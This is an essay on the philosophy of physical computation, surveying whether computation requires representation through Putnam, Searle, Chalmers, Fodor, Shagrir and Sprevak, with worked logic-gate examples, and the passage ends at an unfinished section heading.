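# Does Computation Require Representation? Semantic and Non-Semantic Accounts of What a System Computes

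## What it takes to say which computation a system performs

Theories of physical computation try to say what it is for a physical system, such as a laptop or a brain, to compute. The mathematical theory of computation, which Alan Turing, Alonzo Church and other logicians founded in the 1930s, covers abstract machines and which functions they can compute, but not how those machines relate to physical systems. Philosophers say that a physical system implements an abstract computation when it carries that computation out. They have argued for half a century about what implementation requires and whether it is enough for computing. Some hold that a full answer must mention what the system's states represent, while others hold that physical, functional or mathematical facts are enough.

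The dispute concerns systems that themselves compute, a narrower class than systems that can be modeled on a computer. Astronomers simulate the solar system without concluding that the planets compute their orbits. Rivers and rocks may also have good computational models, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* (2010) points out, but it does not follow that they compute anything.

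### Two questions

The classification question is which physical systems compute at all, and it is still open. Kersten (2026), in *Neal G. Anderson & Gualtiero Piccinini's The Physical Signature of Computation*, contrasts a smartphone, a laptop and a human brain with a bucket of water, a rock and a solar system, and remarks that the obvious view, that only the first three compute, is harder to justify than one might expect. Given that some systems compute, the equivalence question is when two of them perform the same computation. Philosophers use "individuation" both for saying what makes something the computation it is and for saying when two systems perform the same one, which is partly why the questions get mixed up.

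Content (what a state represents) can matter to whether a system computes without mattering to which computation it performs. Shagrir (2022), in *The Nature of Physical Computation*, distinguishes two versions of the semantic view, the view that content helps determine which computation a system performs. One version uses content to separate computing systems from everything else, and the other uses it to sort computing systems into kinds. Jerry Fodor, the philosopher who coined the slogan "no computation without representation", accepted only the first. He held that an adding machine computes and the solar system does not, because only the adding machine processes representations. But he thought that whether two computations are of the same kind depends on their syntax, meaning the form of the symbols and the rules for handling them, regardless of what the symbols represent.

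Shagrir leaves open whether Fodor's combination is consistent, but it appears to be. A bank can require every account to have a holder and still sort accounts into types without considering who holds them. The reverse combination is much harder to defend, because if content always helps determine which computation a system performs, then a system without content performs no computation.

On Shagrir's reading, Michael Rescorla and Tyler Burge hold a mixed position: content matters to some computations, notably those in cognitive science, but not to others. One of Rescorla's examples is a vending machine that takes five- and ten-cent coins, passes between three internal states and releases a Coke. Its rules don't seem to require those states to represent anything. Shagrir agrees, but replies that the machine implements an abstract structure without thereby computing. He and Rescorla therefore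 agree on the facts about the machine but disagree about whether to classify it as computing.

Curtis-Trudel (2019), in *Pluralism and Computational Individuation*, distinguishes performing the same task from performing it in the same way. For example, two programs may both split whole numbers into their prime factors, one by trying every candidate divisor and the other by a faster method. They perform the same computation in the first sense but not in the second. Much of the argument about equivalence goes wrong because people don't say which sense they mean.

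### A device with two gates

A small example fixes the remaining vocabulary. Shagrir, in *Content, Computation and Externalism*, describes an electronic device, borrowed from the philosopher Ned Block, that consists of two gates. Both gates receive the same two inputs, each somewhere between 0 and 10 volts. One gate emits 5–10 volts if both inputs exceed 5 volts, and 0–5 volts otherwise. The other emits 5–10 volts if exactly one input exceeds 5 volts, and 0–5 volts otherwise. (Real components need a gap between the low and high ranges, perhaps from 4 to 6 volts; Shagrir (2018), in *In defense of the semantic view of computation*, ignores this for simplicity, and so does the example here.)

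That describes the device in volts. The voltages are its vehicles, the physical states that a computation operates on, considered apart from any meaning they have.

A labelling assigns symbols to the ranges, here 0 to the low range and 1 to the high range. Under this labelling, one gate computes AND, which yields 1 only when both inputs are 1, and the other computes XOR ("exclusive or"), which yields 1 only when exactly one input is 1. If the symbols also stand for numbers, the device adds two one-digit binary numbers, with the AND gate's output as the left digit of the sum and the XOR gate's as the right.

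| Input voltages | Labelled inputs | AND output | XOR output | As addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| low, high | 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| high, low | 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 + 0 = 1 |
| high, high | 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 + 1 = 2 |

The step from symbols to numbers adds content that is not in the voltages or their labelling. For example, the pair 1, 0 stands for two separate numbers, one and zero, when it is an input, but for the single number two when it is an output, because the output is read as a binary numeral.

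According to what Shagrir calls the received view, the description in 0s and 1s is the one of the three that gives the device's computation. The description in volts is too specific to the hardware, since a device built from other materials could do the same thing. Block's example, which Searle repeats in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, is a gate worked by a cat straining at a leash to get at a mouse. The description as addition is too specific about what the symbols stand for. If they stood for coloured hats instead of numbers, the device would still seem to perform the same computation.

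Shagrir accepts most of this, including the claim that a system's computational structure is some pattern of labelled states, but disagrees about how the labelling is chosen. The same gates can support rival labellings, because their physical states don't come marked as 0 or 1. Before asking what singles out one labelling, it helps to know how free the choice would be without constraints.

### Why a mapping alone is too cheap

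Under the simple mapping theory, the simplest theory of implementation, a physical system performs a computation if we can pair its physical states with the computation's abstract states so that the physical changes mirror the abstract ones in order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a rock to show how easy this requirement is to meet. As the rock warms in the morning sun, its temperature rises from *T* to *T*+1, *T*+2 and *T*+3. If we pair *T* and *T*+2 with 0, and the other two temperatures with 1, the rock goes through the sequence 0101. A NOT gate (a gate that turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0) produces the same sequence when its output feeds back into its input, so by this theory the rock has implemented a NOT gate.

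Hilary Putnam turned this sort of trick into a theorem in an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988). It concerns finite-state automata, abstract machines with a finite number of states and a rule fixing which state follows which. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, sets the proof out step by step. Take an automaton that alternates between two states, A and B, and any ordinary object, say a rock, from 12:00 to 12:07. Outside radiation and gravity keep acting on the rock, so Putnam assumes that it is never in exactly the same total physical state twice. The seven minutes then give seven distinct stretches of physical states, *s*₁ to *s*₇. Define two new physical states by lumping these together:

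- *a* = *s*₁ or *s*₃ or *s*₅ or *s*₇
- *b* = *s*₂ or *s*₄ or *s*₆

Between 12:00 and 12:07 the rock passes through *a*, *b*, *a*, *b*, *a*, *b*, *a*. If we pair *a* with A and *b* with B, the rock implements the automaton. The same method works for any other automaton without inputs and outputs, over any length of time.

John Searle reached a similar conclusion, first in a 1990 address and then in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992). He claimed that the wall behind him was running the word-processing program Wordstar, because some pattern of molecular movement in the wall had the same formal structure as the program. He added that a big enough wall would run any program. Searle offered no proof, but Jack Copeland later supplied one. In the proof, which Shagrir summarises, different parts of the wall serve as a machine's memory registers at different moments.

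If these results stand, their consequences depend on how many computations each object performs. Limited pancomputationalism holds that every object performs at least one. This makes the answer to the classification question less clear, but a rock and a laptop may still perform very different computations. Unlimited pancomputationalism holds that every object performs every computation, which also removes the equivalence question, because any two objects then compute the same things. It would also undermine computer science. Programmers work hard to find faster ways of factoring numbers, but a rock, as Shagrir notes, would already be running both the slow method and the fast one. Putnam and Searle were concerned with the mind. If running the right program is enough for having a mind, and a rock runs every program, then the rock has a mind. Both took this as a reason to reject the theory that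 running the right program is enough.

Searle went further and held that being a 0 or a 1 is a status some observer assigns, unlike mass, which physicists discover in an object. He allowed that a stricter definition of computation would probably stop the wall from running WordStar, but he thought syntax would still depend on an observer.

### Chalmers's reply

Most later writers start from David Chalmers's stricter definition. Chalmers points out that Putnam's rock reproduces only one run of the automaton, while the automaton's rule also covers what would happen in states that a given run never reaches. A system therefore implements the automaton only if, for every transition from P to Q in the specification, being in a physical state paired with P would lead the system into one paired with Q. Putnam's rock fails this test because a slightly different gust of wind could have disrupted the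 sequence, and because nothing corresponds to the states that the run left out.

Chalmers then shows that this requirement alone is too weak. A rock with a clock (a part that steps reliably through a series of states) and a dial (a part that stays wherever someone sets it) has enough dependable states to implement every automaton without inputs. Automata with inputs are harder to implement, because the system must also respond correctly to inputs it never received. Yet an object with a dial and a record of its inputs still implements every automaton with the same input-output behaviour. Chalmers's example is awkward for his own side. One machine prints zero whatever its input. Another tests whether its input is prime, then prints zero either way. With a record and a dial added, the first machine counts as an implementation of the second.

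Chalmers finally blocks Putnam's method by requiring internal structure. He replaces the single undivided state with a list of part-states, [*S*¹, *S*², …, *S*ⁿ], in what he calls a combinatorial-state automaton. Each part-state must correspond to a separate region of the physical system. A rule fixes how each part's next state depends on the preceding part-states and inputs, and the system must obey it for every combination of part-states, including those that never occur. Putnam's method groups whole states together after the fact, so it doesn't ensure that changing one part while leaving the others alone would still produce what the rule prescribes. A fake implementation could ensure this only if every part stored the previous state of every other part. With three parts, it would triple in size at each step and be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times its original size after a hundred steps.

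The two-gate device passes easily. Its gates are separate components, and its table holds for all four input pairs even if a particular device only ever receives low voltages.

Some critics deny that unused possibilities should matter. Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, sets aside Putnam's full theorem and defends a weaker result: over a finite period, every open physical system implements the trace of an automaton's run, that is, the sequence of states it actually passes through. Chalmers can grant that. The quarrel is over whether a trace is enough, and for telling computations apart it plainly isn't. An AND gate that has only ever received two low inputs has the same history as a dead gate stuck at low. Anyone who wants to say that one of them computes AND has to appeal to what it would have done. (Whether a trace could be enough for conscious experience, the question behind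 much of this exchange, is another matter.)

Chalmers concedes other problems. It is logically possible for the absurdly large fakes to satisfy the definition, and the definition may exclude ordinary computers with virtual memory, where one item of data moves between physical locations. Others, including Matthias Scheutz and Peter Godfrey-Smith, want limits on which physical states may be grouped under one label. Shagrir nevertheless judges that Chalmers has removed much of the threat, and that anyone who still thinks a wall runs every program needs a new proof. A theorem about mapping neural networks onto algorithms has since raised the worry again.

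On Chalmers's account, whether a system implements a given automaton is a matter of fact, but the account does not pick out a single automaton for each system. Every object implements a trivial automaton with one state, and most implement several automata. Chalmers lets our purposes decide which true description to use. That is a reasonable reply to Searle, but it only partly settles when two devices perform the same computation, since they can have one automaton in common and differ in the others they implement. Shagrir therefore treats implementation as necessary but not sufficient for computing, and uses content to determine which implemented automaton counts as the system's computation.

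### Facts inside and outside the system

Narrow individuation identifies the computation a system performs using only facts inside the system. Wide individuation also uses facts outside it, such as its surroundings, history or users. If individuation is narrow, two exact physical duplicates perform the same computation wherever they are, but if it is wide, moving one of them may change what it computes.

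The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a thought experiment of Putnam's. Two physically identical creatures process physically identical symbols. One lives among water, and the other among a liquid that looks and behaves like water but has a different chemistry. Each creature's symbol refers to the liquid around it. If what a symbol refers to helps determine which computation a system performs, the creatures are in different computational states, although nothing inside them differs.

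Wide and semantic views of computation are distinct, and neither implies the other. Shagrir separates three claims: that content affects which computation a system performs, that content depends on the environment, and that computation depends on the environment. The first two together support the third, but computation could also depend on the environment for reasons unrelated to content. Gualtiero Piccinini, the chief defender of the mechanistic account, holds that it does. On his account, a computing system is a mechanism with the function of processing vehicles by a rule, and facts outside the mechanism can affect what that function is even if nothing is represented.

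Content can also be narrow, meaning that it depends only on what is inside the system. Gabriel Segal individuates computational states by narrow content. Frances Egan appeals to mathematical content, the numbers or other mathematical objects that a theory assigns to a system's inputs and outputs. Physical duplicates share this content too, so her proposal is hard to classify. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses it under the semantic account, while Shagrir lists her among that account's opponents. An argument that outside facts help to fix a computation therefore does not show that meaning does. To show that, the argument must also rule out every other outside fact that could serve.

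| View | Which systems compute at all? | When do two perform the same computation? |
|---|---|---|
| Simple mapping (the target of Putnam and Searle) | Almost any object | When both map onto the same automaton, which almost any two objects do |
| Chalmers | Any system whose causal structure matches an automaton, so every system computes something | When both implement the same automaton; content plays no part |
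| Fodor | Only systems that process representations | When their syntax is the same; content plays no part |
| Shagrir | Only systems whose states have content | When they share the structure that content picks out |
| Rescorla and Burge | Some systems with content and some without | Content matters in some cases only |
| Egan | Systems that a theory correctly describes as computing a mathematical function | When their mathematical content is the same; what they represent in the world plays no part |
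| Piccinini | Mechanisms with the function of processing vehicles by a rule | When their mechanisms follow the same rule over the same kinds of vehicle; content plays no part |

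## Fodor: no computation without representation

In *The Language of Thought* (1975), Fodor began his case for the slogan with what psychologists' theories assume about choosing what to do and drawing conclusions from evidence. Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella has to consider both options, estimate what would follow from each, and rank the results. At least one of those options will never happen, so it can affect her choice only if something in her represents it. Similarly, to test a hypothesis against evidence, a person needs some way of representing both. Deciding and inferring therefore operate on representations, and Fodor took such processes to be computations. *In defense of the semantic view of computation* records his early version of the slogan as "no representations, no computations".

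This is an argument to the best explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* sums it up: our best psychological theories posit a system of mental symbols, often called Mentalese, so we have good reason to believe that it exists. The argument is only as good as those theories. It also concerns minds, and does not yet imply that a pocket calculator must represent something to compute.

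The general claim appears in *The Mind-Body Problem* (1981), an article Fodor wrote for *Scientific American*. If Enrico believes that Galileo was Italian, his belief is about Galileo, and it is true only if Galileo was Italian. Fodor asks where such properties come from. Causes and effects aren't enough to give a state these properties, because a mousetrap also has characteristic causes and effects but is neither true nor false. Symbols, however, can be about things. So Fodor supposes that having a belief means standing in a certain relation to a mental symbol, and that the belief gets its meaning from the symbol. This fits the comparison of minds with computers, he says, because a computation is a causal chain of states linked by operations on formulas that already have an interpretation. There is no computation without representation on this account because Fodor includes interpreted formulas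 in his description of computation, but the article gives no separate argument that every computer needs them.

### The formality condition

Fodor had set out the other half of his view a year earlier, in *Methodological Solipsism Considered as a Research Strategy in Cognitive Psychology* (1980), which John Haugeland reprinted in *Mind Design*. He wrote that computational processes are symbolic because they operate on representations, and formal because they respond only to something like the shapes of those representations, never to their meaning, truth or reference. He called the second requirement the formality condition, and admitted that he couldn't make it precise because nobody has a complete list of semantic properties to exclude. Syntax is his main example of form, but a process that rotates a mental image would also count as formal, even though an image has no obvious grammar.

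A machine might answer a baseball question by printing that Robin Roberts won 28 games. The programmer may take the printout to be about Roberts, but that interpretation has no effect on the machine's operations. Fodor's other example is Terry Winograd's program for discussing and rearranging a set of toy blocks. The blocks did not exist, and the programmer set the machine's memory to what it would have contained if they had. Any beliefs the program had were false, but this made no difference to its processing.

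Fodor argued that if minds are computers, the senses write symbols into memory, and what happens next depends on which symbols they write. A demon at a typewriter could produce the same results by entering the same symbols. A psychologist who studies mental computation can therefore proceed as if nothing existed outside the thinker. Fodor called this strategy "methodological solipsism" in the title of his paper.

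Fodor's main reason for accepting the condition is that people act on the way they represent things. Oedipus courted Jocasta but would not have courted his mother, even though Jocasta was his mother. The two descriptions refer to the same woman, so their reference can't explain the difference. Two mental symbols with different forms can explain it, since each can have its own effects. Fodor also suspected that the condition was unavoidable. The instructions "do this if P is true" and "do this if you believe that P is true" can call for different actions, but nobody could try to follow them in different ways, because once you have done your best to find out whether P is true, there is nothing further to check. He offered this argument only as a sketch and said he wasn't sure how it should go.

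### From "P and Q" to "P"

A process that ignores meaning might seem bound to produce nonsense. To see why it need not, imagine a machine that stores sentences as strings of marks, with brackets around every compound sentence. It applies one rule:

1. Start at the left of the string and keep a count, adding one for each opening bracket and subtracting one for each closing bracket.
2. Stop at the first "and" that occurs while the count is one. If there isn't one, do nothing.
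3. Copy everything between the first bracket and that "and", and store the copy as a new sentence.

Given "(P and Q)", the machine stores "P". Given "((A or B) and C)", it stores "(A or B)". Given "((A and B) or C)", it does nothing, because the only "and" occurs while the count is two. Every step depends only on the shapes and order of the marks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind* explains that a machine can duplicate any operation that is sensitive only to syntax, so the procedure is mechanical.

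Now suppose that the marks mean what they mean in English. A sentence of the form "P and Q" is true only when both parts are true, so whenever the machine starts from a true sentence, the sentence it stores is also true. The rule never mentions truth, but it preserves truth because whoever wrote it chose a rule that suits the meaning of "and". Whether the result is good reasoning therefore depends on whether the rule suits what the marks mean. If "and" had meant "or", the machine would have gone through the same steps, because only the form of the marks determines what it does, but with P false and Q true it would have gone from a true sentence to a false one.

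Logicians have rules of this sort for all of elementary logic, and Fodor proposes that thinking works the same way. The proposal is most convincing for deduction. In *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way* (2000), Fodor came to doubt that it could cover inference to the best explanation, where almost anything a person believes may be relevant.

### Does syntax already involve meaning?

In Fodor's mixed position, whether a system computes depends on whether its states have content, while which computation it performs depends on their syntax. This position looks odd given the formality condition, under which computational processes cannot respond to what states represent. A desktop computer would count as a computer, unlike a stomach, because its states represent something, yet the fact that they do would have no effect on how it computes.

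This is strange but not contradictory, and Fodor has a reason for requiring computation to involve content. A process can preserve truth only if its symbols mean something, so we can ask whether a process reasons well only if it has meaningful symbols, which digestion lacks.

Interpreters disagree about whether Fodor held this mixed position. Shagrir thinks he did, and cites a later book, *The Elm and the Expert* (1994). But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, Fodor held that semantic properties help to individuate every computational state, even though no transition between states is sensitive to them. The 1980 paper lends some support to both readings. It treats content as necessary for a process to be computational, but allows psychologists to sort mental states only by form when they explain behaviour. Part of the disagreement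 probably comes from the two uses of "individuation".

Tim Crane (1990) argued that there is no syntax without semantics, which would remove the oddity. If he is right, sorting computations by syntax already means sorting them partly by content, and Fodor's view becomes thoroughly semantic.

Fodor's loose use of "formal" makes this harder to assess. Devitt (1991), in *Why Fodor Can't Have It Both Ways*, points out that Fodor treats "formal" and "syntactic" as rough synonyms when they aren't. In the ordinary sense, a symbol's form is physical, such as a pattern of switches in a computer. Its syntax, such as being a noun or a sentence, depends on its role among other symbols. A spoken sentence and its written version have the same syntax but very different shapes, and two identical printouts of "Dad is cooking" may differ in syntax. Shape alone therefore doesn't determine syntax, and Crane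 proposes that meaning does.

But Devitt's definition suggests another candidate, the role itself. In the bracket-counting machine, "and" works as a connective because the machine splits strings at that mark, and we can describe this without saying what "and" means. Schweizer replies differently in *Cognitive Computation sans Representation*, arguing that Crane shows at most that outside theorists would have to interpret mental sentences to recognise and catalogue them, and that the machinery would run the same way whether or not anyone did. That is true, but it doesn't quite answer Crane, whose claim is about what makes a state the syntactic state it is. The appeal to role answers him better, provided a symbol's role picks out only one syntax. Shagrir and Mark Sprevak deny something close to this when they argue that one device can fit rival logical descriptions and that content determines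 which one applies.

### Stich, Schweizer and the work that content does

Stephen Stich argued that if mental processes respond only to syntax, as the formality condition requires, psychologists might as well describe them only in syntactic terms, a conclusion Fodor resisted. Stich called this the syntactic theory of mind in *From Folk Psychology to Cognitive Science* (1983). A psychologist who adopts it maps each cognitive state, without regard to its meaning, onto an abstract syntactic object, so that the syntax of these objects captures how the states cause one another and how they connect with stimuli and behaviour. Stich was puzzled that Fodor accepted the formality condition but still explained behaviour by what people believe and want.

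Fodor replied in *Psychosemantics* (1987) that Stich had confused laws with the mechanisms behind them. It is more or less a law that tall parents have tall children. Genes explain how this happens, and the genetic explanation doesn't refer to tallness. In the same way, the laws of psychology are stated in terms of content, while the mechanisms that sustain them are computational. In an unpublished paper that Devitt quotes, Fodor added that the states covered by one psychological law may differ greatly in syntax, because different computations can produce similar effects. Two people who believe their building is on fire will usually both head for the exit, even if they store that belief in quite different forms. A psychologist who looked only at syntax could miss what they have in common.

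Devitt finds this answer too easy, because defenders of any threatened folk theory could save it by assigning it to "a different level". He sets two requirements. The folk theory must explain something that the lower-level theory doesn't, and the lower-level facts must fix the higher-level ones, as facts about genes fix a tendency to grow tall. He thinks Fodor meets neither. The second failure looks more serious, because Fodor came to think that content depends on a thinker's relations to the world. Putnam's physically identical creatures share all their inner syntax but think about different things because they live among different liquids, so inner syntax can't fix content.

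Fodor later responded that syntax need not guarantee content, as long as the two go together reliably in worlds with laws like ours. Brook and Stainton (1997), in *Fodor's New Theory of Content and Computation*, reconstruct this response from *The Elm and the Expert*. By then Fodor held that content consists in causal or lawlike relations between symbols and things in the world. He compared the link between syntax and content to the one between looking like a dollar bill and being one. Looking like a dollar bill doesn't make something a dollar bill, but things that look like dollar bills usually are, because the police catch counterfeiters. He argued that cases like Putnam's don't actually arise, and that cases like that of Oedipus, where someone has two symbols for one person and doesn't know it, are rare accidents.

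Brook and Stainton object that Fodor never identifies anything that keeps content and syntax matched. The only candidate they can think of is natural selection, and Fodor disliked evolutionary explanations of the mind. They accept, however, that the match would still be reliable with a few unsystematic exceptions. If so, Fodor can keep psychological laws about content, but the match becomes a lucky fact about creatures like us that he still has to explain.

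Schweizer goes further than Stich, who still expected the brain to contain a separate piece of syntax for each ordinary belief, such as the belief that lager quenches thirst. Schweizer sees no reason to expect this. He argues that the formal procedure determines every step of a computation and the physical mechanism carries out those steps, so content plays no further role. Facts outside a system can affect its processing only by changing something inside it. Strong sunlight may disrupt a laptop, for example, but only by overheating its components. Schweizer doesn't deny that brains contain maps and other internal stand-ins for things in the environment, but he regards talk of what they represent as convenient shorthand for how an organism's inner workings are calibrated to its surroundings.

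Fodor could accept much of this, since the formality condition already says that content adds no causal influence to a computation. But Schweizer's argument applies to syntax as well. He also holds that a mechanism's physical properties are responsible for everything it does, and by the same reasoning syntax has no causal role either. The natural defence of syntax is that it captures patterns shared by machines built from different materials. But then content may be justified in the same way, by capturing patterns shared by minds with different syntax, as in the case of the burning building. Psychologists would have to find out whether there are enough such patterns and whether descriptions without content would miss them.

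### Machines whose symbols mean nothing

One standing objection to the slogan comes from the mathematics of computation. Each instruction of a Turing machine tells it to print a symbol or move one square, and then which state to enter, given its current state and the symbol it is reading. No instruction mentions what a symbol means. Schweizer points out that the other standard definitions of computability don't mention meaning either, and that a definition which adds content replaces a precise notion with a vague one. His example is a simple machine that checks whether strings of symbols obey the grammar of a formal language, which it can do even if the strings aren't about anything. The objection is especially awkward for Fodor because, as Susan Schneider notes, Turing's definition of computation over uninterpreted symbols inspired the language-of-thought hypothesis. Piccinini (2015), in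 *Does Computation Require Representation?*, holds that we can define almost any standard example of a computing system without mentioning representations, and he instead offers an account of computers as a kind of mechanism.

A defender of the slogan can reply that mathematical definitions often leave out things that every physical example needs. Geometers define triangles without saying what they are made of, but every physical triangle is made of something. So the objection isn't decisive by itself, but the reply gives no reason to think that physical computers need content.

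Another reply is that mathematical notation has to be interpreted. A Turing machine operates on marks, so to say that it doubles numbers, we have to say which marks stand for which numbers, perhaps three strokes for the number three. That is correct for functions on numbers. But Schweizer's grammar checker computes a function on the strings themselves, so we don't have to say what they stand for.

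The slogan therefore looks too strong as a claim about every possible computer. Schweizer suggests that its supporters should say only that there is no *cognitive* computation without representation, though he goes on to reject that claim too. Fodor's 1975 argument supports at most this narrower claim, because its premises are about choosing and inferring, and a grammar checker doesn't have to do either.

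### Can computation explain content?

The other standing objection is that the slogan makes it circular to explain representation in terms of computation. Many philosophers have hoped that computation would help explain how minds represent things. But if a process counts as a computation only because its states already represent something, the computation can't explain why they do.

Fodor replies that he never used computation to explain how symbols get their content. In the 1980 paper he insisted that research on formal operations can't tell us how symbols are interpreted. He supposed that his thought about Robin Roberts is about Roberts because of how the two of them are causally placed in the world. Computation instead explains how a physical process can pass from true thoughts to other true thoughts. Causal relations explain content, and content explains computation, so the account is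 not circular.

The 1981 article comes closer to one. In it, Fodor says that a mental symbol's meaning depends on its functional role, which includes its links to stimuli, behaviour and other mental states. For example, the belief that John is tall normally results from seeing him and leads to the belief that someone is tall. If we could identify that last link only by calling it an inference or a computation, we would have assumed the content we set out to explain. Fodor can avoid this by describing the link as purely causal, but he then has to say, without mentioning content, which of a state's many causal links matter for its meaning. He conceded that no philosopher was ready to say exactly how functional role determines meaning.

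So Fodor can avoid the circularity only if he has a theory of content that doesn't rely on computation. Hutto, Myin and colleagues, in *The Cognitive Basis of Computation*, add that such a theory can't rely on social conventions either, if computation is supposed to explain the cognition that makes conventions possible. They judge that no existing theory, whether causal, informational or biological, meets these requirements. Fodor himself was pessimistic about this in 1980. He argued that a scientific account of how thoughts connect with salt would have to describe salt as NaCl, so psychologists would have to wait for chemistry, and eventually for the rest of science, before they could say how thoughts relate to their objects.

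The lack of a theory of content doesn't show that mental states have no content, since people could refer to salt long before they had a theory of reference. But it does give anyone who hopes to explain content through computation a reason to define computation without content. That reason would be much weaker if someone successfully explained content in terms other than computation, a point Shagrir credits to Joe Dewhurst.

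## Shagrir and Sprevak: meaning decides between rival descriptions of one machine

Fodor based his argument for the semantic view on theories of the mind. Shagrir and Mark Sprevak base theirs on the fact that one machine can fit several logical descriptions, and its physical properties don't favour any of them. This applies to pocket calculators as much as to brains.

Suppose a gate with two inputs emits 5 volts when both inputs are at 5 volts, and 0 volts otherwise. If the high voltage counts as 1 and the low voltage as 0, this is an AND gate. But nothing in the gate requires the higher voltage to stand for 1. If high counts as 0 and low as 1, the same gate computes OR, which yields 0 only when both inputs are 0.

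| Input voltages | Output voltage | High is 1, low is 0 | High is 0, low is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| low, high | low | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| high, low | low | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| high, high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |

Fresco, Copeland and Wolf (2021) report in *The indeterminacy of computation* that the engineer Ralph Slutz gave essentially this example in about 1950. Philosophers now speak of computational indeterminacy when a system's physical behaviour fits two or more computations equally well.

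### Sprevak's defence

Sprevak used this gate in 2010 in the last of his three arguments that computing requires content. In *Rejecting the Received View*, Dewhurst sets out all three arguments and tries to answer them.

Sprevak's first argument appeals to the clearest examples of computing. Turing's model was a clerk who follows rules without thinking and turns some ink marks into others. Sprevak takes both the clerk's marks and the signals in an electronic computer to represent something. He admits that this is far from conclusive. Most computers also run on electricity, but that doesn't make electricity necessary for computing.

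Sprevak then considers two machines that do the same calculation, one with electrical signals and the other with marbles. Their inputs are physically different, so he concludes that the machines are equivalent because their inputs and outputs represent the same things. He also imagines two machines that are identical inside, but one processes chess moves and the other predicts the stock market. People are inclined to say both that these machines compute different functions and that they are in some sense equivalent. Sprevak can accept both judgements, because the machines' states represent different things but we could easily interpret them as representing the same things.

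The marble example doesn't show much by itself. A labelling can pair marbles and voltages with the same symbols without specifying what the symbols stand for. Sprevak therefore needs a reason to think that labellings depend on content, and he uses the gate to provide one. He argues that nothing makes the gate compute AND rather than OR until something determines which voltage represents 1.

A sceptic could reply that AND and OR are the same computation when one gate carries out both. Each table describes a gate that gives one of two values only if both inputs have that value, and the tables differ only in whether that value is called 1 or 0. Someone who thinks it makes no difference whether symbols stand for numbers or coloured hats may well think it also makes no difference which value is called 1. Fresco and colleagues consider a similar proposal, that we should say only that such a gate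 computes one function or the other. They object that this is less informative than either answer, but it could still be right. This kind of reply is less effective against Shagrir's example.

### Gates with three levels

Shagrir returns to the two-gate device that adds one-digit binary numbers and supposes that its gates actually distinguish three voltage ranges: low (below 2.5 volts), middle (2.5 to 5 volts) and high (above 5 volts).

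- The first gate emits a high voltage if both inputs are high, a low voltage if both are low, and a middle voltage otherwise.
- The second gate emits a high voltage if exactly one input is high, a low voltage if both are low, and a middle voltage otherwise.

To describe these gates in 0s and 1s, we have to sort three ranges into two groups. If we put the threshold at 5 volts, low and middle both count as 0. If we put it at 2.5 volts, middle counts as 1 along with high. Dewhurst (2016), in *Individuation Without Representation*, works out the results row by row. Three of the nine rows only reverse the order of the inputs, which leaves these six:

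| Input voltages | First gate emits | Second gate emits | Threshold at 5 volts | Threshold at 2.5 volts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | low | low | 0, 0 → 0 and 0 | 0, 0 → 0 and 0 |
| low, middle | middle | middle | 0, 0 → 0 and 0 | 0, 1 → 1 and 1 |
| middle, middle | middle | middle | 0, 0 → 0 and 0 | 1, 1 → 1 and 1 |
| low, high | middle | high | 0, 1 → 0 and 1 | 0, 1 → 1 and 1 |
| middle, high | middle | high | 0, 1 → 0 and 1 | 1, 1 → 1 and 1 |
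| high, high | high | middle | 1, 1 → 1 and 0 | 1, 1 → 1 and 1 |

With the threshold at 5 volts, the first gate computes AND and the second computes XOR, so the device still adds. With the threshold at 2.5 volts, both gates compute OR, so the device gives the same answer twice. The sceptic can't attribute this difference to a choice of names, because exchanging 0s and 1s can't turn a description in which the gates compute different functions into one in which they compute the same function.

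Unlike the mappings in Putnam's theorem, both descriptions meet Chalmers's conditions for implementation, and each group is a continuous range of a single quantity. But not every grouping works. Suppose that low and high both count as 0 and middle counts as 1. The first gate then yields 0 for two low inputs and 1 for one low and one high input. The labelled inputs are 0, 0 in both cases but the outputs differ, so the gate does not compute a function under this grouping.

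Shagrir adds a third gate, which emits a high voltage if both inputs are high, a low voltage if at least one is low, and a middle voltage otherwise. This gate computes AND whether we label the middle range 0 or 1. But when both inputs are in the middle range, it goes from 0, 0 to 0 under the first labelling and from 1, 1 to 1 under the second. So a gate can compute the same function under two labellings and still take a different step under each.

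He claims only that some systems implement several automata in this way. But three-level gates can be parts of larger circuits that have memory as well as logic. He therefore argues that, for any automaton made of gates, we could build a device that implements both it and a different automaton of the same size. Such a device might be expensive and have no practical use, but his argument requires only that someone could build it.

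### Grouping and interpretation

A labelling specifies which voltages belong together and which symbol each group gets. In *On Two Different Kinds of Computational Indeterminacy*, Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir argue that philosophers have conflated two kinds of indeterminacy. In functional indeterminacy, a system's physical states can be grouped in more than one way, as with the three-level gates. In interpretative indeterminacy, the groups stay the same but could stand for different things, as with Sprevak's gate. A system may have both kinds, one or neither.

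The second kind also affects systems that work with ordinary numbers. Suppose a device adds, returning 3 when given 1 and 2. If we instead take the state that stood for each number n to stand for 2ⁿ, the same run takes 2 and 4 to 8, and the device multiplies. Slide rules work this way. Moving one scale along another adds two lengths, but because the scales are logarithmic, the user reads off a product.

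Fresco and colleagues give an example from the locust. A neurone called the lobula giant movement detector responds to objects on a collision course, and its activity typically triggers the animal's escape. They argue that the main body of this cell fits two descriptions: it adds its inputs, or, if those inputs are logarithms, it multiplies the underlying quantities. Nobody could decide between these descriptions by measuring only the cell body's inputs and outputs. A scientist who prefers one has to look beyond the cell body, for instance at neighbouring structures. Fresco and colleagues don't regard this as a defect, and they speculate that brains may save resources by using one structure for several tasks.

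Shagrir allows that giving the same groups new content often leaves the computation unchanged, so it isn't obvious that he should count swapping 0 and 1 as a change of computation. His argument depends mainly on grouping. Sprevak's gate shows a difference in computation only if we already accept that the two interpretations matter.

### Functions that survive the exchange

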